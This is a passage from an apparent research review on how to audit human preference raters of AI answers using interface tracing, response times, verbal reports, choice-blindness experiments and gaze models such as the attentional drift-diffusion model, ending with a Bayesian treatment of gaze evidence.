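Reisen and colleagues stressed that students saw about the same amount of information and searched in much the same direction with either method, and they judged Mouselab more convenient. But students took 1.8 times as long with Mouselab, which is within the range that Lohse and Johnson found for gambles, and the share of their looks that went back to something already seen was half as large. The two studies largely agree on time and rereading.

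They disagree mainly about choices, and the phone experiment is weak evidence on that point. When students faced the same set of phones under both methods, they made the same decision 73% of the time, but nobody measured how often they would have repeated a decision under the same method. In Kim, Seligman and Kable (2012), *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, people who saw the same pairs of gambles twice, with an eye tracker both times, chose consistently about 79% of the time. The comparison is rough because that task was different and had fewer possible responses, but it suggests that ordinary inconsistency could account for most of the changed decisions about phones.

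Several features of the phone experiment would also have made the methods more alike. The students had chosen and ranked the attributes beforehand, so they knew where everything would be. The cells were large enough that students could read only one at a time, even when all of them were uncovered. Of the 27 students, 26 described eliminating phones that failed on some attribute, a strategy that needs only one fact at a time.

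The last point matters because Glöckner and Betsch (2008) argue that people who can see all the information at once often weigh many pieces of it together, quickly and automatically. In their view, having to open cells one by one suppresses this and pushes people into slower, deliberate steps. If that is right, Mouselab should interfere most when people have to combine probabilities with amounts of money, and much less when they are crossing phones off a list. The results for gambles and phones fit this pattern, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to confirm it.

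### Separating the hiding from the hand

Unlike ordinary viewing, Mouselab hides the information and makes people uncover it by hand. Franco-Watkins and Johnson separated these two differences by dividing 78 students into three groups of 26. They gave the students 40 choices between gambles, with eight facts on the screen each time. One group saw all the facts, the second opened a cell by looking at it, and the third had to open cells with the mouse.

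| Average | Everything visible | Opened by looking | Opened with the mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at cells | 18.3 | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| Length of a look | 271 ms | 475 ms | 574 ms |
| Share of cells seen | 91% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| Looks that returned to a cell | 49% | 31% | 38% |
| Search index | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

Hiding the cells alone made people look longer at each one and return less often. Using the mouse accounted for most of the delay. The mouse group took significantly longer to decide than either of the other groups, and those two did not differ reliably from each other. Multiplying the number of looks by their average length gives about 5 seconds of looking per choice when everything was visible, 6 when people opened cells by looking, and 9 when they used the mouse. The search index did not differ reliably between the groups, and the sequence of moves between cells was also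 similar.

These results partly support Glöckner and Betsch. Hiding information clearly changed how people took it in, but the evidence that it changed their choices is weaker. Overall, the method had no significant effect on choices. In two of the five types of gamble, the group that opened cells by looking took more risks than the mouse group (59% to 39% in one type and 37% to 21% in the other). Both groups had hidden cells, so hiding alone can't explain the difference. Franco-Watkins and Johnson had not predicted it, and with five types compared, it could be chance.

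### What an interface does to raters

If the findings about gambles carry over to text, raters who have to uncover an answer to read it will read more of it than they normally would and go back to it less often. Ben, who skims the fourth sentence on an ordinary page, might notice the word "overnight" when he has to guide a spotlight across it. The record would accurately show what he read with the spotlight but would be a poor guide to how he reads ordinary pages.

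The loss of rereading could be more harmful. Franco-Watkins and Johnson cite work by Gray and Fu in which people who had to move the mouse to reveal information made more errors and learned more slowly. Its title describes people "ignoring perfect knowledge in-the-world for imperfect knowledge in-the-head". A rater who finds that the second answer contradicts the first should go back and compare the wording, but if going back takes effort, she may rely on her memory instead. The interface could then make her less likely to check the decisive passage, even if it makes her more likely to see it.

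Having to uncover the text might even change which answers a rater prefers. Long answers take more work to uncover, so raters could resent padding they would otherwise have skimmed. A developer who wanted to correct for a bias toward length might welcome that, but the labels would no longer represent how people judge answers when they read normally.

Comparisons within one interface are probably more reliable than absolute figures. Earlier Mouselab studies found that people spend proportionally more time on probabilities when they choose between gambles than when they name a price for one. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with an eye tracker in 24 people. A developer could similarly use blurred text to test whether raters read less of each answer late in a shift, and trust that difference more than any estimate of how much they read on an ordinary page. The comparison still fails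 if the interface affects the two conditions differently, for example because moving the spotlight becomes more tiring as the shift goes on.

A developer can measure part of the distortion by showing raters the same pairs of answers on either a plain page or a blurred one, assigned at random. Ordinary logs from both pages would show how much longer the blurred page takes, and planted errors would show whether raters catch more mistakes on it. If the labels differ, the interface has changed the judgments, but raters may have read differently even if the labels match.

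## What can response times and raters' own explanations show?

A server can record how long a rater takes on every label at almost no cost and, unlike blurred text or covered cells, without changing how people read. This response time covers everything the rater did between seeing the answers and submitting a verdict, so it shows little unless it is very short. A rater's own explanation is far more detailed, but psychologists have argued for almost fifty years about when to believe such accounts.

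### Setting a reading-time floor

An auditor can use known reading speeds to estimate the shortest time in which someone could plausibly have read an item. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies covering 18,573 participants. Adults reading English non-fiction silently averaged 238 words a minute, and most fell between 175 and 300. Many researchers had given 300 as the normal speed, partly because of a table that seems to describe ten undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

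Suppose a prompt and its two answers contain 356 words altogether.

| Way of reading | Words per minute | Time for 356 words |
|---|---|---|
| Slow end of the usual range | 175 | 122 seconds |
| Average for non-fiction | 238 | 90 seconds |
| Fast end of the usual range | 300 | 71 seconds |
| Skimming for ideas | 450 | 47 seconds |
| Scanning for particular words | 650 | 33 seconds |
| Limit for reading with understanding | 1,000 | 21 seconds |

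To finish the item in 20 seconds, the rater would have had to read about 1,070 words a minute. Brysbaert cites a review by Rayner and colleagues, who concluded that nobody can read faster than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding. The rater therefore can't have read the whole item properly. At 300 words a minute, she could have read about 100 words, or 28% of the item.

The speeds for skimming and scanning come from Ronald Carver, who believed that readers have five distinct speeds. Brysbaert found evidence for just one difference, between reading and scanning, so those two rows are only rough guides.

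The right minimum response time depends on what happens to people who answer faster. *Reducing speeding in web surveys by providing immediate feedback* (Conrad, Tourangeau and colleagues, 2017) used a minimum of 350 milliseconds per word. For 356 words that comes to 125 seconds, which would flag an average reader who finished in 90. Such flags did little harm in those surveys, because they only triggered a message asking people whether they wanted to reconsider. A developer who plans to discard labels or withhold pay needs a much lower minimum, perhaps 21 seconds here, and will catch only the most blatant cases.

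The floor on response times should also suit the text and the reader. In one experiment that Brysbaert reviews, people read easy passages at 262 words a minute and difficult ones at 182. People also read more slowly in a second language.

Looking for mistakes can take longer still. In the Minnesota Speed of Reading test, students had to mark a word that spoiled each paragraph. They read 154 words a minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978. At those speeds, 356 words would take 139 to 164 seconds. Brysbaert left such tests out of the average, though they resemble a rater's job more than ordinary reading does. An auditor should also count only the words that are new to the rater, who may already have read the prompt in an earlier comparison.

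### When a fast verdict is a guess

A verdict can be sound even if the rater didn't have time to read everything. If one answer is in the wrong language or breaks off after a line, a rater can rightly reject it within five seconds, and a specialist may find a fatal error in the opening sentence. Conrad and colleagues accept that someone who thinks quickly or already has an answer in mind may respond carefully in very little time, and that such responses are hard to tell from careless ones.

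Educational testers can study the difference more easily because their questions have right answers. Wise and Kuhfeld (2019), in *What Happens When Test Takers Disengage?*, used data from MAP Growth, a computer-based test for schoolchildren. Answers given too quickly for a pupil to have understood the question were much less accurate than slower ones. Stronger pupils normally get more answers right, but this was generally not true of the rapid answers. Pupils who guessed rapidly also preferred the options in the middle of the list. They were right about a third of the time when the correct option was B, but only about a seventh of the time when it was D.

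Researchers can use this drop in accuracy to set a time threshold. *How Do Test Takers Interact With Simulation-Based Tasks?* describes plotting the share of correct answers at each response time and finding the point where it rises clearly above chance. *Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing* uses a simpler rule because it rarely flags honest answers. That rule sets the threshold at 10% of the average time for a question, up to ten seconds. If raters averaged 90 seconds on the 356-word item, the threshold would be nine seconds, and the 20-second verdict would pass.

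A developer could plot raters' accuracy against their response times, using pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. If careful raters were right 70% of the time, the developer would need about 25 verdicts in each band of response times for the 20-point difference to equal two standard errors.

The plot could still fail to reveal a rater who judges answers only by length, unless the developer includes many pairs in which the shorter answer is better.

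Many preferences have no right answer, but researchers can sometimes check whether a rater's answers contradict each other. *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students* compared ratings of feeling "anxious" and feeling "relaxed", which ought to move in opposite directions. When students spent one second or less per item, the two ratings were essentially unrelated, with a correlation of −0.04. Only 44 of 33,626 completed questionnaires were that fast.

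Repetitive answers can add to the evidence from response times. *Speeding in Web Surveys* (Zhang and Conrad, 2014) links very fast answers to "straightlining", or giving the same response to one question after another. A rater who decides in seconds and nearly always picks the answer on the left gives more reason to suspect carelessness than one who is only quick.

Every time threshold misclassifies some people, because the response times of guessers and honest respondents overlap. Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues (2026), in *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions*, call such errors inevitable. *Gauging Misclassification in Rapid Guessing Identification in a Fast-Paced Vocabulary Test* compared nine threshold-setting methods. The methods misclassified between 8.0% and 9.6% of answers from Finnish speakers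 and between 8.7% and 16.4% from speakers of other languages. A developer whose raters work in a second language should therefore check whether a time threshold is fair to them.

Response times are also much worse at catching people who are careless only some of the time. In *Careless responding detection revisited* (2024), Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues asked 357 conscripts to watch a man in a video and rate his personality on 60 statements. They told one group to answer honestly, another to rush through the whole questionnaire, and another to rush through only the last third. Given one careless and one honest conscript, guessing would identify the careless one 50% of the time. Comparing their average response times would raise that to 87% if he had rushed throughout, but only to 68% if he had rushed at the end.

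A measure of how consistently each person answered related statements did well in both cases, at 88% and 86%. But the conscripts were acting on instructions and trying not to get caught, so ordinary carelessness may look different.

### Why a slow verdict shows little

At 238 words a minute, Anna needs about 8 seconds to read the first three sentences of the rice answer and 14 to read all five. Differences in reading speed easily hide that gap. A slow reader who stops after the third sentence and a fast reader who finishes the answer would both take about 11 seconds.

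Longer response times can also include a phone call or a daydream. Brysbaert describes an experiment in which Daniel and Woody gave students a textbook chapter to read. Students observed in a laboratory took 34 minutes, while students at home reported taking 69. The home readers did no better on a quiz, although they took it later, which may have disadvantaged them. Feng and colleagues found that readers spent almost a second longer on a sentence when their minds had wandered, and understood it less well. Mézière and colleagues found no such slowing in first-pass times on single words, so some of the extra time may come from pauses and rereading.

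*Racing the Clock* (Read, Wolters and Berinsky, 2021) argues that sorting people into "fast" and "attentive" ignores those who are slow and inattentive. Its method groups people by how their response times vary from question to question. A developer could adapt the idea by checking whether a rater takes longer over longer items. Someone who spends 40 seconds on every comparison, whether it contains 80 words or 800, probably isn't reading the longer ones in full.

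Warning people that they answered too fast slows them down. In the six experiments by Conrad and colleagues, between 37% and 85% of people who received no warnings answered at least one of seven key questions in less than the minimum time. Warnings reduced speeding on later questions, and in the experiment with arithmetic questions they made one subgroup more accurate, so some people seem to have used the extra time to think. But a rater who knows the minimum time can also wait until it has passed without thinking about the question, and her response time will look normal.

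### Can people report why they chose?

A rater's explanation could show what she was doing in that time, if she knows. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgments. In one of their experiments, people compared four identical pairs of stockings. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that they preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason. Instead, they described nonexistent differences in quality. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people are asked why they made a judgment, they often give a plausible theory, much as an outsider would, and sincerely believe it is self-knowledge.

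Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon answered in 1980 that verbal reports can be reliable if researchers ask for the right thing. In their theory, someone who thinks aloud voices information already in her attention, while someone who explains a choice has to do extra work to find a cause and may invent one. Thinking aloud can't reveal a process that never enters attention, such as recognising a familiar word.

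Ericsson and Simon could accept the stocking result, because the experimenters asked for causes after the choice. It is harder to tell how much of a judgment passes through attention. While thinking aloud, Carla might say "steaming hot, so the bacteria are dead", which would show that she had understood the false claim and accepted it from general knowledge. A gaze record couldn't show this. But if the answer's confident tone also swayed her without her noticing, she wouldn't mention it.

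Yang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Eye-Tracking and Verbal Reports in L2 Reading Process Research*, considered a list of 47 strategies for reading in a second language. They judged that eye tracking alone could confidently identify 13 of them, mainly kinds of skimming and scanning. It could not reveal readers' use of background knowledge or their reasons for a choice. But the list came from readers' verbal reports, so the comparison favoured verbal reports.

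### Does thinking aloud change the work?

Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts that thinking aloud may slow people down but should not change how they reason. Russo, Johnson and Stephens tested this in *The validity of verbal protocols* (1989) with four kinds of task. Thinking aloud made people more accurate at choosing between gambles and less accurate at mental addition. Both results are evidence against the prediction.

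In *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) pooled 94 studies with almost 3,500 participants. On average, thinking aloud had no detectable effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03), but asking people to describe or explain their thoughts improved it. All the methods tended to make tasks take longer.

Russo and colleagues found that thinking aloud improved performance on some tasks and worsened it on others, and an average effect near zero can hide such differences. The pooled result makes large distortions less likely in general, but a developer would still need to compare silent raters with raters who think aloud. The improvement from explaining matters more in practice, because developers who collect reasons usually ask raters to explain their choices rather than think aloud. Raters who must justify their choices may judge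 better than they otherwise would, in which case their accuracy would overstate that of raters who give no reasons.

Talking also significantly distorted eye-movement data in *Impact of Think-Aloud on Eye-Tracking* (Prokop, Pilař and Tichá, 2020), where 14 managers talked while playing a business simulation and 17 played silently and reported their thoughts after each round. Delayed reports avoid that problem but depend on memory. Two people in a pilot test who waited until the end of the game, which usually lasts 20 to 40 minutes, could describe only their general strategy. A developer who wants delayed reports from raters should therefore collect them after each comparison rather than at the end of a shift.

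Yang, Hu and colleagues also asked participants how thinking aloud or having their eyes tracked had affected them while they filled gaps in a text. Eight of the nine who thought aloud reported some negative effect, as did 13 of the 17 who used an eye tracker, though most of those 13 called it small or temporary. One woman wrote that, because she knew about the eye tracker, she tried not to look at any word for too long or to look away from the screen to think, which an auditor could not detect from her gaze record.

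### Choice blindness

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a way to test people's explanations for a choice without knowing the true reasons for it. They showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they often gave detailed and confident reasons for a choice they had not made. The researchers called this choice blindness.

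People are better at noticing changes to their recorded answers on moral and political questions. When Hall, Johansson and Strandberg reversed answers on a questionnaire, people noticed 33% to 50% of the reversals at the time, according to Wu. Someone with a settled view on a public issue has more to compare a false record with than someone who has just glanced at two strangers.

Wu tried the experiment on preference labelling. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of short answers from AI models. After some choices, workers saw a new page with one answer, presented as the one they had selected, and were asked to justify selecting it. Four times per worker, the page showed the answer they had rejected. Workers pointed out the swap in 18 of 200 cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 never pointed one out.

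In one case, a worker chose an explanation of why people call Lucifer the "morning star" that mentioned the planet Venus. The next page showed the rival answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the worker praised that answer for its "specific and accurate information".

The figure of 9% makes the workers look more oblivious than they were. Wu used AI models to sort all 200 explanations by what they drew on, and then checked the results by hand:

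| Content of the explanation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the answer shown is the wrong one | 18 | 9% |
| Details from the answer the worker had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details from the answer the worker had rejected | 42 | 21% |
| Vague praise that could fit either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

Only the 42 explanations in the third row clearly defend the wrong answer. The 69 in the second row suggest that workers remembered something about their real choice, even though a different answer was on the screen. Some workers may have noticed the swap and taken it for a software fault. Nine workers who had not reported any swap later described it in a questionnaire.

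The outputs in each pair may also have been hard to tell apart. The workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often construct preferences on the spot from cues in the situation. A worker with such a weak preference would have little reason to object when the page showed the opposite preference as hers.

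The experiment doesn't show that workers' original choices were careless, although Wu presents the missed swaps as a problem for the labels themselves. Workers made their choices before the swap, and a normal platform would have recorded them correctly. The experiment does give reason to doubt the workers' explanations. Those written after an unreported swap did not differ in length or timing from those written about real choices, so a developer couldn't have used either measure to identify them.

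### Written reasons as evidence

Developers sometimes ask raters to write a short reason for each label. More specific reasons give better evidence of how closely the rater read. If Anna writes "clear and helpful", she gives no sign of what she read. If she writes "It says to put the rice in the fridge within an hour", she shows that she got through the first sentence. If she writes "it says reheating makes rice safe after a night on the counter, which is wrong", she has almost certainly read the decisive sentence, understood it and judged it against something she knew.

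Even then, the reason doesn't show when she read the text. A rater can choose after three seconds, then go back to the text to find something to write. Hiding the answers before asking for a reason would prevent that, but it would also test her memory, much like a recall question after the verdict. A rater could also have a chatbot write her reason. Wu disabled copying and pasting, but a determined worker could still retype the chatbot's text.

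If a rater's explanation doesn't mention an error, that is only weak evidence that the rater missed it. Ben would not mention the rice on the counter because he never took in the sentence, but a careful rater might leave it out because she has room for one point and considers another more important. Asking every rater to list any factual errors would make an omission stronger evidence, but it would also prompt them to look for errors, which they might not do otherwise.

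Written reasons are least reliable as evidence of what influenced the verdict. David could truthfully write that the claim about reheating is false and that the answer is well organised, but neither remark would show whether the error affected his choice. Nisbett and Wilson discovered the effect of position by comparing how often people chose identical stockings in different places, not by asking people about it. A developer could similarly show some raters the rice answer with the false sentence and others a version with that sentence corrected, then compare how often each version wins.

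## Does looking longer at an answer mean weighing it more carefully?

Gaze and cursor records measure how long a rater spent on each answer. That time is evidence that the rater had the information in the answer, but much weaker evidence of how she used it, including whether she weighed it carefully. In *Exploring predecisional behavior*, Payne, Braunstein and Carroll (1978) separated the question of what information a person has when she decides from the question of how she processes it. They argued for using several methods to answer both, including records of which facts people look up and of what they say.

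Later researchers tracked people's eyes as they looked freely at two options, and found that people tend to look longer at the option they go on to choose. Researchers still disagree about why. A person might look longer at an option because she already likes it, or come to like it because she is looking at it. She might also have already decided and be looking at her choice while she reaches for the key.

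### A model in which looking tilts the choice

Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, proposed that looking at an option temporarily gives it more weight. They started from the drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. The total *V* starts at zero and moves up or down a little every millisecond. If it reaches +1 the person chooses the item on the left, and if it reaches −1 she chooses the one on the right. In the new version, the attentional drift-diffusion model, the movement also depends on where she is looking:

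While she looks left: V(t) = V(t − 1) + d(L − θR) + noise

While she looks right: V(t) = V(t − 1) + d(θL − R) + noise

L and R stand for how much she likes each item, and d sets the speed. Theta (θ), which ranges from 0 to 1, is the fraction of its value that an item keeps while she looks at the other one. Gaze makes no difference if θ is 1, while the item she isn't looking at has no effect if θ is 0.

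Krajbich and colleagues fitted the model to 39 hungry students. The students rated 70 snacks on a scale from −10 to 10, then made 100 choices between pairs and had to eat one of the snacks they chose. The best fit for the whole group had d = 0.0002 per millisecond, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 and θ = 0.3, a 70% discount. When the researchers fitted each student separately, θ averaged 0.52, so the discount for a typical person may be smaller.

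Suppose someone rates both snacks at 5. While she looks left, the total rises on average by 0.0002 × (5 − 0.3 × 5) = 0.0007 per millisecond, or 0.7 per second. While she looks right it falls at the same rate. If she divides her time evenly, the two cancel out and only the noise decides. If her eyes spend 60% of the time on the left snack, the average drift is 0.14 per second toward choosing it. The standard formula for a drift-diffusion process then gives the chance that she chooses left, on the simplifying assumption that her eyes switch quickly between the snacks:

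| Share of looking time on the left snack | Average drift per second | Chance of choosing left |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.14 | 67% |
| 75% | 0.35 | 85% |
| 100% | 0.70 | 97% |

She likes the snacks equally in every row, so gaze alone produces the difference. The total can even move toward the worse snack while she looks at it. If the left snack has a value of 5 and the right one 8, looking at the left one moves the total toward it, because 5 is more than 0.3 × 8.

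When the values are negative, looking at an option pushes the total away from it. This fits earlier experiments reported in *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling*, in which people were more likely to choose items they looked at longer, but less likely to if the items were aversive. If the same holds for raters, looking longer at an answer could make them more likely to choose it when both answers are good and less likely when both are bad.

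This model doesn't include checking. The person already knows how much she likes each snack, and looking longer doesn't correct a mistaken rating. A rater comparing two answers has to read them to find out how good they are, so the model could describe at most what happens after she has formed an impression of both. If it does apply to her, extra looking biases her label.

The snack experiment also gives a reason not to treat a slow choice as a careful one. Students decided about 211 milliseconds faster for every extra point of difference between the two ratings. They took longest over snacks they liked about equally, where a mistake would have mattered least.

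### The gaze cascade

In *Gaze bias both reflects and influences preference*, Shimojo, Simion and colleagues (2003) showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. People divided their gaze evenly at first, but just before answering they looked more and more at the face they would choose. The researchers called this the gaze cascade and explained it as a loop in which looking at a face increases liking, which attracts more looking.

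In *Orienting and Preference* (Simion, 2005), five people judged 19 pairs of faces that others had rated as about equally attractive. By the time they decided, the chance that they were looking at the face they chose had risen to 83%. The rise was smaller when one face was clearly more attractive. Simion took this as support for the loop, reasoning that gaze contributes more when the faces differ little in attractiveness.

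Other groups of five chose the rounder face or the less attractive one. Simion's curves rise in all of these tasks, though they rise less steeply and level off earlier, whereas *The effect of gaze-contingent stimulus elimination on preference judgments* describes the cascade as absent from them. People who had to pick the less attractive face looked increasingly at the face they liked less. Some of the shift must therefore reflect the choice a person is about to make, whether or not she likes the face.

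Glaholt and Reingold concluded that a strict version of the cascade theory does not hold, according to *Using Eye Tracking to Trace a Cognitive Process* (Gidlöf, Wallin and colleagues, 2013). In their account, the length of early looks reflects a first screening of the options, while frequent looks near the end reflect comparison between them. A single total dwell time would combine the two.

### Experiments that control where people look

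To find out whether looking causes liking, researchers have to decide for people where they look. Shimojo's group showed two faces alternately on the left and right of the screen, one for 900 milliseconds at a time and the other for 300. People had rated the faces beforehand, and the computer paired those with the closest ratings. Simion reports how often people then preferred the face they had seen for longer:

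| Condition | People | Chose the face shown longer |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes follow the faces, 2 repetitions | 15 | 51.2% |
| Eyes follow the faces, 6 repetitions | 15 | 59.0% |
| Eyes follow the faces, 12 repetitions | 13 | 59.2% |
| Faces alternate in the centre, no eye movement | 10 | 45.8% |
| Eyes stay in the centre, faces at the sides | 10 | 49.8% |
| Eyes follow the faces, choose the rounder one | 10 | 51.8% |

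A version with one face above the other gave 60.2%. The effect appeared only when people moved their eyes and judged attractiveness, so Simion concluded that moving the eyes toward a face, as well as seeing it for longer, influences preference. But the control groups were small. A later replication in *Facilitating animacy perception by manipulating stimuli exposure time* found 57.0% for preference and 49.9% for roundness, but its first set of experiments could not separate the effects of eye movements and viewing time.

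The average effect across the literature is smaller. *A Meta-Analysis On the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice* (Bhatnagar and Orquin, 2020) combined 18 articles and found that people chose the option favoured by the attention manipulation 53.3% of the time, where 50% means no effect. The later *A Meta-Analysis on the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice* (2022) separates the results by method. The figure was 54.1% when researchers controlled total viewing time, 53.2% when they controlled the last look, and 50.7% when they controlled the first look. The first-look result did not differ reliably from chance. Correcting for a small publication bias lowered the figures slightly.

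These experiments make it hard to dismiss the effect of looking, and it may not be limited to preferences. Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017), in *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*, found that steering people's attention also biased simple perceptual choices, although the roundness tests had found no such effect. But a shift of about four percentage points is much less than we would expect if people discounted the option they weren't looking at by 70%. In the snack table, looking at one of two equal options for 75% of the time gives an 85% chance of choosing it. People chose the face they saw for 75% of the time in only about 59% of choices. The comparison is rough, because it sets faces against snacks and the experimenters fixed the viewing times, but the gap is large.

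In *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026) test a model that one of them had helped to create. They suggest that some of the link between gaze and choice arises after the decision. In their account, a person settles on a snack, her eyes jump to it, and she presses a key a moment later. The eye tracker records extra looking at the chosen snack that had no influence on the choice. Averaged over many trials, these sudden jumps would look like the gradual rise of the gaze cascade.

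A reanalysis of data from six food-choice studies tested two predictions of the attentional model. Because the model multiplies value by a discount, gaze should matter more when both options are attractive. If someone spends 60% of the time looking at one of two equally rated snacks, for example, the chance of choosing it should be 67% when both are rated 5 and 80% when both are rated 10. The last look should therefore predict the choice better when both snacks are well liked. It did not in any of the four datasets that allowed the test, and in some it predicted the choice less well. The model also implies that people who choose the snack they had rated lower must have looked at it unusually long, but the extra time spent on the chosen snack was about the same whether or not the choice agreed with the ratings.

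A model in which gaze only follows the decision reproduced both results, as well as the gaze cascade. The share of looks at the chosen snack also kept rising for 200 milliseconds after the key press, when looking could no longer affect the choice. But the model could not explain why, in trials with two or three looks, a longer first look made people more likely to choose the snack they had seen first. Combining the two models did not fit all the data either. Zylberberg and colleagues conclude that gaze probably reflects both the decision process and its aftermath. For an auditor, this makes gaze data from the last second or so before a click the least trustworthy part of the record.

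### Gaze and choices between AI-generated images

*Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a rater's work than the studies of snacks and faces, because it uses the format of preference labelling. Thirty people each saw 60 text prompts, each with two AI-generated images side by side, for 1,800 trials in all. They chose the image they preferred, with no time limit and no criteria, and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. A choice took 11 seconds on average.

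The gaze cascade appeared again. People looked at the two images about equally until roughly a second before the key press, and by the end they were looking at the chosen image about 80% of the time. The researchers then trained a program to predict the choice from gaze and tested it on people whose data it had not seen:

| What the program used | Correct predictions of the choice |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
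| Where the first look fell | About 50% |
| All gaze measures except the place of the last look | 67.6% |
| All gaze measures | 75.1% |
| Where the last look fell, alone | 76% |

The last look alone did as well as all the measures together, and it is the measure most likely to come after the decision. Papadopoulos and colleagues argue from the 67.6% that gaze favours the chosen image throughout the trial. Their data don't quite establish this, because the final second alone could account for the whole difference in dwell time. People spent 2.30 seconds on the image they chose and 2.13 on the other, a difference of 0.17 seconds, with the final second included. If the share of looks at the chosen image rises steadily from 50% to 80% during that second, it averages 65%. Someone who looked only at the images would then spend 0.65 seconds on the chosen image and 0.35 on the other, a difference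 of 0.30 seconds.

Gaze also gave some information about confidence. The researchers combined low and medium confidence into one "uncertain" group, and a program that always answered "uncertain" would be right 55% of the time. Using response time raised accuracy to 58.1%, and using the number of times the eyes switched between the images raised it to 66.1%. Using all the gaze measures together gave only 62.4%.

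Switches have a smaller advantage over response time on another measure, the chance that the program ranks a random confident trial above a random uncertain one (70% with switches, 66% with response time). Longer trials don't fully explain the switches, because people also switched more often per second when they were unsure (0.38 times, against 0.31 when they were highly confident). The gaze cascade did not differ reliably with confidence.

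Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that developers could use switching to give confident labels more weight in training or to filter out uncertain ones. This could work against developers who want to keep the labels that people examined most closely. A rater who goes back and forth between two similar answers, finds a small mistake in each and remains unsure may have examined them more closely than any other rater did. Someone who always picks the longer answer can be confident at once. The researchers also suggest sending uncertain cases to a second rater, which carries less of this risk.

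### Predicting a choice without knowing how it was made

The image experiment shows that gaze can predict a preference, but it wasn't designed to show whether people examined the images. The researchers measured looks at each image as a whole, not at particular parts. They had also removed pairs with severe flaws, and there was no known defect that only a careful person would have found.

A program could predict raters' choices perfectly from their gaze and still be useless for checking how carefully they examined the answers. Just before clicking, a rater will probably look at the answer she is about to choose, whether she has checked every sentence or simply picked the longer answer. Her last look would predict her choice equally well in either case, so it couldn't be used to tell which method she used.

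Dwell time is even harder to interpret for text, because long answers take longer to read and raters may reread the answer they are about to choose. Even the best-supported link between looking and thinking, the looser form of the eye-mind assumption, is about processing words, not about how much weight they get in a verdict. David, who noticed the false claim about reheating rice but had already made up his mind, could look at that sentence for ten seconds without it affecting his choice.

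### How much a long look should change an auditor's mind

Experiments usually set how people decide and then record the traces this leaves, such as eye movements. In one described by Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues, Horstmann and colleagues told some people to deliberate and others to decide intuitively. Those who deliberated made more fixations and looked at more of the information, often repeatedly, but their individual fixations did not last longer. This kind of experiment shows how often a trace appears when people deliberate. An auditor has to make the reverse inference, from the trace to whether the person deliberated.

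Bayes' rule connects the two:

odds of checking, given the trace = odds of checking beforehand × (how often checking produces the trace ÷ how often the alternative produces it)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the trace is not evidence of care, no matter how many careful people leave it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor has 1,000 comparisons. The rater checked the answers carefully in 400. In the other 600, she couldn't decide between the answers and checked nothing. Dwell time was long in 80% of the careful comparisons and 60% of the undecided ones, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.6 = 1.33. She opened an outside source in 40% of the careful comparisons and 5% of the undecided ones.

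| Trace | Careful checking (400) | Indecision (600) | Likelihood ratio | Share with the trace that were careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long dwell | 320 | 360 | 1.33 | 47% |
| Short dwell | 80 | 240 | 0.5 | 25% |
| Opened a source | 160 | 30 | 8 | 84% |

Before looking at any record, the auditor should put the chance that a given comparison was careful at 40%. If the rater spent a long time on it, that chance rises only to 47%, so more than half of the comparisons with long dwell times still involved no checking. If the rater opened a source, it rises to 84%, but most careful raters never opened one.

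The likelihood ratio for a long dwell time depends as much on what raters do when they aren't checking as on the dwell time itself. If the other 600 raters had glanced at the answers and clicked, perhaps only 5% of them would have had long dwell times. The ratio would then be 16, and a long dwell time would be strong evidence of checking. An auditor therefore needs some idea of what the other raters are doing before relying on dwell time. When the two answers are similar, indecision is a likely alternative to checking.

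Counting how often people look back at something may not solve the problem. Gidlöf and colleagues tracked 40 people at a supermarket's pasta shelves and found that, in the main stage of the task, those choosing a product looked back at items more often than those searching for a specified one. This supports a link between looking back and comparing. But Gidlöf and colleagues also point out that people look at something again because they have forgotten it or didn't take it in the first time. In the image experiment, frequent switching was associated with low confidence. A rater who rereads an answer four times might therefore be checking it, or might have lost her place.

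Combining several traces helps only if they add separate information. If a second trace has a ratio of 2 and is independent of long dwell among both careful and undecided raters, the auditor can multiply the 1.33 for long dwell by 2 to get 2.67. Dwell time, number of fixations and number of returns all grow as a rater takes longer, so multiplying their ratios would count much of the same evidence more than once. Papadopoulos and colleagues suspected this kind of overlap when adding more gaze measures made their predictions of confidence worse. Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues recommend combining different methods so that one can offset some of another's weaknesses.

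## What do raters read before choosing between two model answers?

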